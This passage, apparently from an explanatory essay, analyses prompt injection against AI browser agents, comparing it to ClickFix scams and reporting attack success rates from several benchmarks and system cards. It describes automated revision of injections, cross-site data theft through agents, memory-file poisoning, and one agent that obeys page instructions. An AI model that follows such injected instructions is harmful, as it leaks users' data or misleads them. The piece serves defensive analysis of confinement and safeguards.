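This is a plausible reading of the dates, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. The traffic figures come from security companies' own customers, and criminals were also finding other ways to make money, such as malicious email attachments. Drive-by downloads never disappeared. In 2025 and 2026, hacked Ukrainian sites infected iPhones that had exploitable software flaws.

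### What attackers did instead

Many attackers stopped looking for flaws in the browser and began to deceive the person using it. Some hacked sites showed a fake browser update. Since about 2024, a method called ClickFix has become common. A page shows a false error message or captcha and tells the visitor to paste a command into the computer and run it. The browser's sandbox doesn't help, because the visitor runs the command outside the browser. Deception is now a main method, but Kaspersky's attack page of 2007 used it as a fallback, on visitors whose browsers it could not exploit.

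ClickFix depends on a person following its instructions, but an agent that controls the whole computer could carry out every step without its user.

Prompt injection is more like ClickFix than like a drive-by download. ClickFix uses words to persuade a person who already has permission to act, and prompt injection does the same to an agent. This precedent is discouraging for attempts to repair the agent, because attackers turned to people after browser makers fixed their software, and nobody knows how to stop people from being persuaded.

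### Fixing a flaw and training a tendency

When a browser maker fixes a flaw, the old exploit always fails on updated copies. Engineers know which lines of code they changed and can check that the exploit no longer works. An attacker then has to find another flaw, which may take months of skilled work.

Training changes how likely a model is to follow an injection, but it doesn't show developers which injections still work, and an attacker whose first wording fails can try another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

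If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of a dozen would succeed about 90% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always would. The measured 78.6% is lower, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some test situations and never in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so a low success rate in one setting is poor evidence about another.

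An attacker on the open web may not need to retry, because many agents can read the same page. If an injection works on one agent in a thousand and 100,000 agents read it, about 100 will follow its instructions.

Agents have one advantage over the browsers of 2008, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everybody at once. Google continually tests Chrome's agent with automatically generated attack pages, according to Parker, and concentrates on injections in social media posts and advertisements and on attacks that could do lasting harm. It measures the attack success rate after each engineering change and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. A company would take these measures if it expected the risk to persist. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

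### Injections as found and injections revised

In the BrowseSafe++ tests, the injections as originally worded rarely achieved the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise them, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The table shows how often each agent failed, with the last two columns rounded.

| Agent's model | Original wording | Revised, all goals | Revised, goal is to change the answer | Revised, goal is to change something else |
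|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 97% | 91% |

A model's resistance to the original injections (first column) tells us almost nothing about its resistance to revised ones (second column). Kimi K2 was among the most resistant models to the original injections and the least resistant to revised ones. A developer who tested an agent only on injections collected from the web could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was safe.

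The last column covers goals that required the agent to change something in its environment, such as files or messages, rather than only mislead the user. All seven models resisted these goals better, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was about fivefold. The published rates imply that in roughly 70% of the tasks the goal was only to mislead the user, so the overall figures would be lower in a test that concentrated on theft or damage, though still high for most of the models.

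These rates describe a determined attacker and an agent without a product's other safeguards. The attacker learned from each failure, whereas someone who posts an injection in a forum comment usually gets no feedback from the agents that read it. This lack of feedback protects popular products less, because an attacker can subscribe to one and study it privately, much as exploit writers could buy the browsers they attacked. The models also share some weaknesses. On 284 of the tasks (28%), the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models, though it revised the injection separately for each.

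### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes much lower figures. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of agents running in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, with ten attempts in each of 110 simulated browsing environments. The strongest safeguard, called auto mode, checks incoming content for injections and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions.

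| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Cowork always has some of the safeguards on, so no customer uses the configuration in the second column. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that they all occurred in low-severity situations.

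Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.28% of attempts in this test and on 30.66% of tasks in BrowseSafe++. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's testers developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for Sonnet 5 or for auto mode. The attacks still worked on several current models. The zeros therefore show that auto mode stops strong attacks designed for a different target.

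Anthropic's coding tests suggest how much a better attacker can achieve. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built an automated attacker and later a stronger version with longer training. Against Claude Opus 5 without injection safeguards, the first succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the second in 90.93%. Anthropic's injection checks reduced the second attacker's success rate to 18.21%. Both attackers had trained on the 40 situations used in the test, which Anthropic considers much more generous to attackers than real conditions, and coding is a different task from browsing. But the model was the same in both tests, so the success rate depended at least as much on the attacker as on the model.

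Old models can also remain in use behind a new one, much as an old copy of Java could remain in use with an up-to-date browser. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving a cyberattack or biological weapons, Fable 5.1's product passes it to an earlier Claude model. In the browsing test, 11% of attempts went to Claude Opus 4.8, and these accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Roughly 17% of the attempts Opus 4.8 handled succeeded, compared with under 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself. The redirected attempts may have been harder, so the comparison isn't exact.

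Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Comparisons between companies are scarcer. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer, and uses attacks that had worked on several models. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result from another company. Most of the other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these results, and the other models may have run with different safeguards, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

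A good benchmark result can quickly become outdated. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported that attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate against it within 15 attempts. In the Fable 5.1 card, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and situations, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. The testing conditions had also changed, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

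### Confining an agent that may be misled

Browser makers designed browsers to limit the damage from flaws they had not found. A sandbox restricts what an attacker can reach after taking control of the code that displays a page. The same-origin policy separates sites from one another inside the browser, so a script on an attacker's page in one tab cannot read a bank's page open in another. Site isolation strengthens this separation by handling different sites in separate processes, as Lee, Keum and colleagues explain.

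An agent can carry information across the boundaries that a browser enforces between sites. If it can read a bank's page and type on an attacker's, an injected instruction may cause it to copy an account balance from the first to the second. The attacker's script never accesses the bank's page, and the browser treats the agent's typing much like the user's own.

The Chrome design that Parker described in December 2025 tries to restore some of the separation. It combines the read-only and read-and-write lists of sites, the separate check of each action, and the requests for the user's approval. When the checking model rejects an action, the planning model has to try something else, and after repeated rejections the user can take over. Chrome also asks the user before it signs in with a saved password.

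Suppose that during the kettle errand, a review site contains an injection telling the agent to send the user's address to a stranger's website. The injection may well fool the planning model. But the stranger's site has nothing to do with kettles, so the component that controls the lists should refuse to add it, and the checking model should reject the action. Neither receives the injection's text, so its wording can't influence them directly.

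The design lets information flow from any readable site to any site where the agent may act, because a shopping agent, for example, has to use what it learned from a review when it visits a shop. If the attacker controls the shop, or the component wrongly judges the attacker's site to be relevant, the lists no longer block the attack. Parker gives no attack success rates for the combination.

Confinement is most useful against the goals in the last column of the BrowseSafe++ table, because those require an action that software can block. It does little to stop the agent from giving a false answer, the goal that the attacker achieved most often against every model.

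### Seven browsers tested

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how well seven agentic browsers kept sites apart (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built pages with embedded frames, hidden text and forms, then asked each agent what it could read and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its agent mode.

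| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed on a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
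| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |

The four configurations at the bottom could both read another site's frame and type on a page, the two abilities an attacker needs to move information between sites. In those products, the separation between sites depended entirely on the model's resistance to injection. Chrome's result fits Parker's description of a first version that did not yet restrict reading.

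A harmful advertisement is probably the most realistic case. Advertisements often sit in a frame that comes from another site, and the same-origin policy stops them from reading the page around them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that a frame could use Atlas's agent mode to steal content from the surrounding page. A page could also steal content from a frame inside it, though sites with private information often block other sites from embedding them.

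Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts inside pages, including in frames from other sites. An attacker who gained control of the agent could use such scripts to do far more than click and type.

The researchers examined what would happen after an injection worked, not how often injections succeed. In their basic test of obedience, the user told the agent to do what the page said. Atlas's agent mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The report did lack one, but the BrowseSafe++ results suggest that a persistent attacker would often manage to inject instructions successfully.

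Chat memory can carry information across the boundary between sites without any injection. Some of the agents combined facts from different sites the user had visited earlier, so a fake bank page could give a false telephone number that the agent might repeat when the user later asked how to reach the bank. Later work listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that injections planted in an agent's memory files can affect future sessions as well as the current one. An attacker who reaches the memory could therefore keep some influence after the task ends, as malware stayed on a computer after a drive-by download.

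OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, and the other products have probably changed. The variety is still informative because seven companies had no common answer to the question of what an agent may read.

### What confinement costs

Firefox AI Mode was the safest product in the Washington study and also the most limited. Its agent received the text of a page only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. It could not click or type, so neither an injection nor the user could make it buy anything. The more useful products in the table mostly gave their agents more of what an attacker would want.

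The trade-off may be less severe than those products suggest. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing agentic browsers often moved information between sites in ways the same-origin policy is meant to prevent, even when nobody was attacking them. They built a system called SOPGuard to enforce the policy on an open-source browser, and report that the agent stayed useful and slowed down only slightly. The security company Trail of Bits also recommends extending the policy to agents. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft from products left unnamed because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

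The browser's same-origin policy was easier to define than an equivalent rule for agents. A script on one site almost never has a good reason to read a visitor's bank page, so a browser can forbid it for everyone. An agent may have a good reason to copy an address from an email into a shop's delivery form, because its user asked it to. The rule for agents therefore has to depend on the user's request, which is often vague. "Sort out my trip" could justify opening an airline's site, a calendar, a bank and a dozen others.

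Asking the user settles such cases only if the user thinks about the question. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research on browser warnings and Windows permission requests showing that people often miss warnings or approve requests out of habit. They conclude that developers should not depend on users paying attention. People also use agents to avoid supervising a task, so an agent that stops to ask at every step is much less useful.

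Developers have made very different choices about when an agent should ask for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that ChatGPT's agent asked before sensitive operations, whereas Comet continued on its own once the user had started it. Comet's users avoid interruptions but lose the last chance to stop a payment. The index found no published safety tests specific to Comet's agent.

A better arrangement would ask the user about only a few decisions. A shopping agent could open pages and fill a basket without asking, then request approval once, at payment, showing the seller and the price. Parker's design comes close to this, though Google expected to adjust it after seeing how much friction it caused. The browser itself should request the approval, because a misled model might describe the purchase inaccurately.

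Software can also make some permission decisions. A study listed by the Washington lab examined what influences people when they give an agent access to data, then used the results to train a model to predict their choices. This would interrupt users less often, but a model trained on people who approve everything may learn to approve everything too. Anthropic's auto mode instead judges whether an action is dangerous. Its browsing test measured only attacks, so the result doesn't show how often auto mode would block a legitimate purchase.
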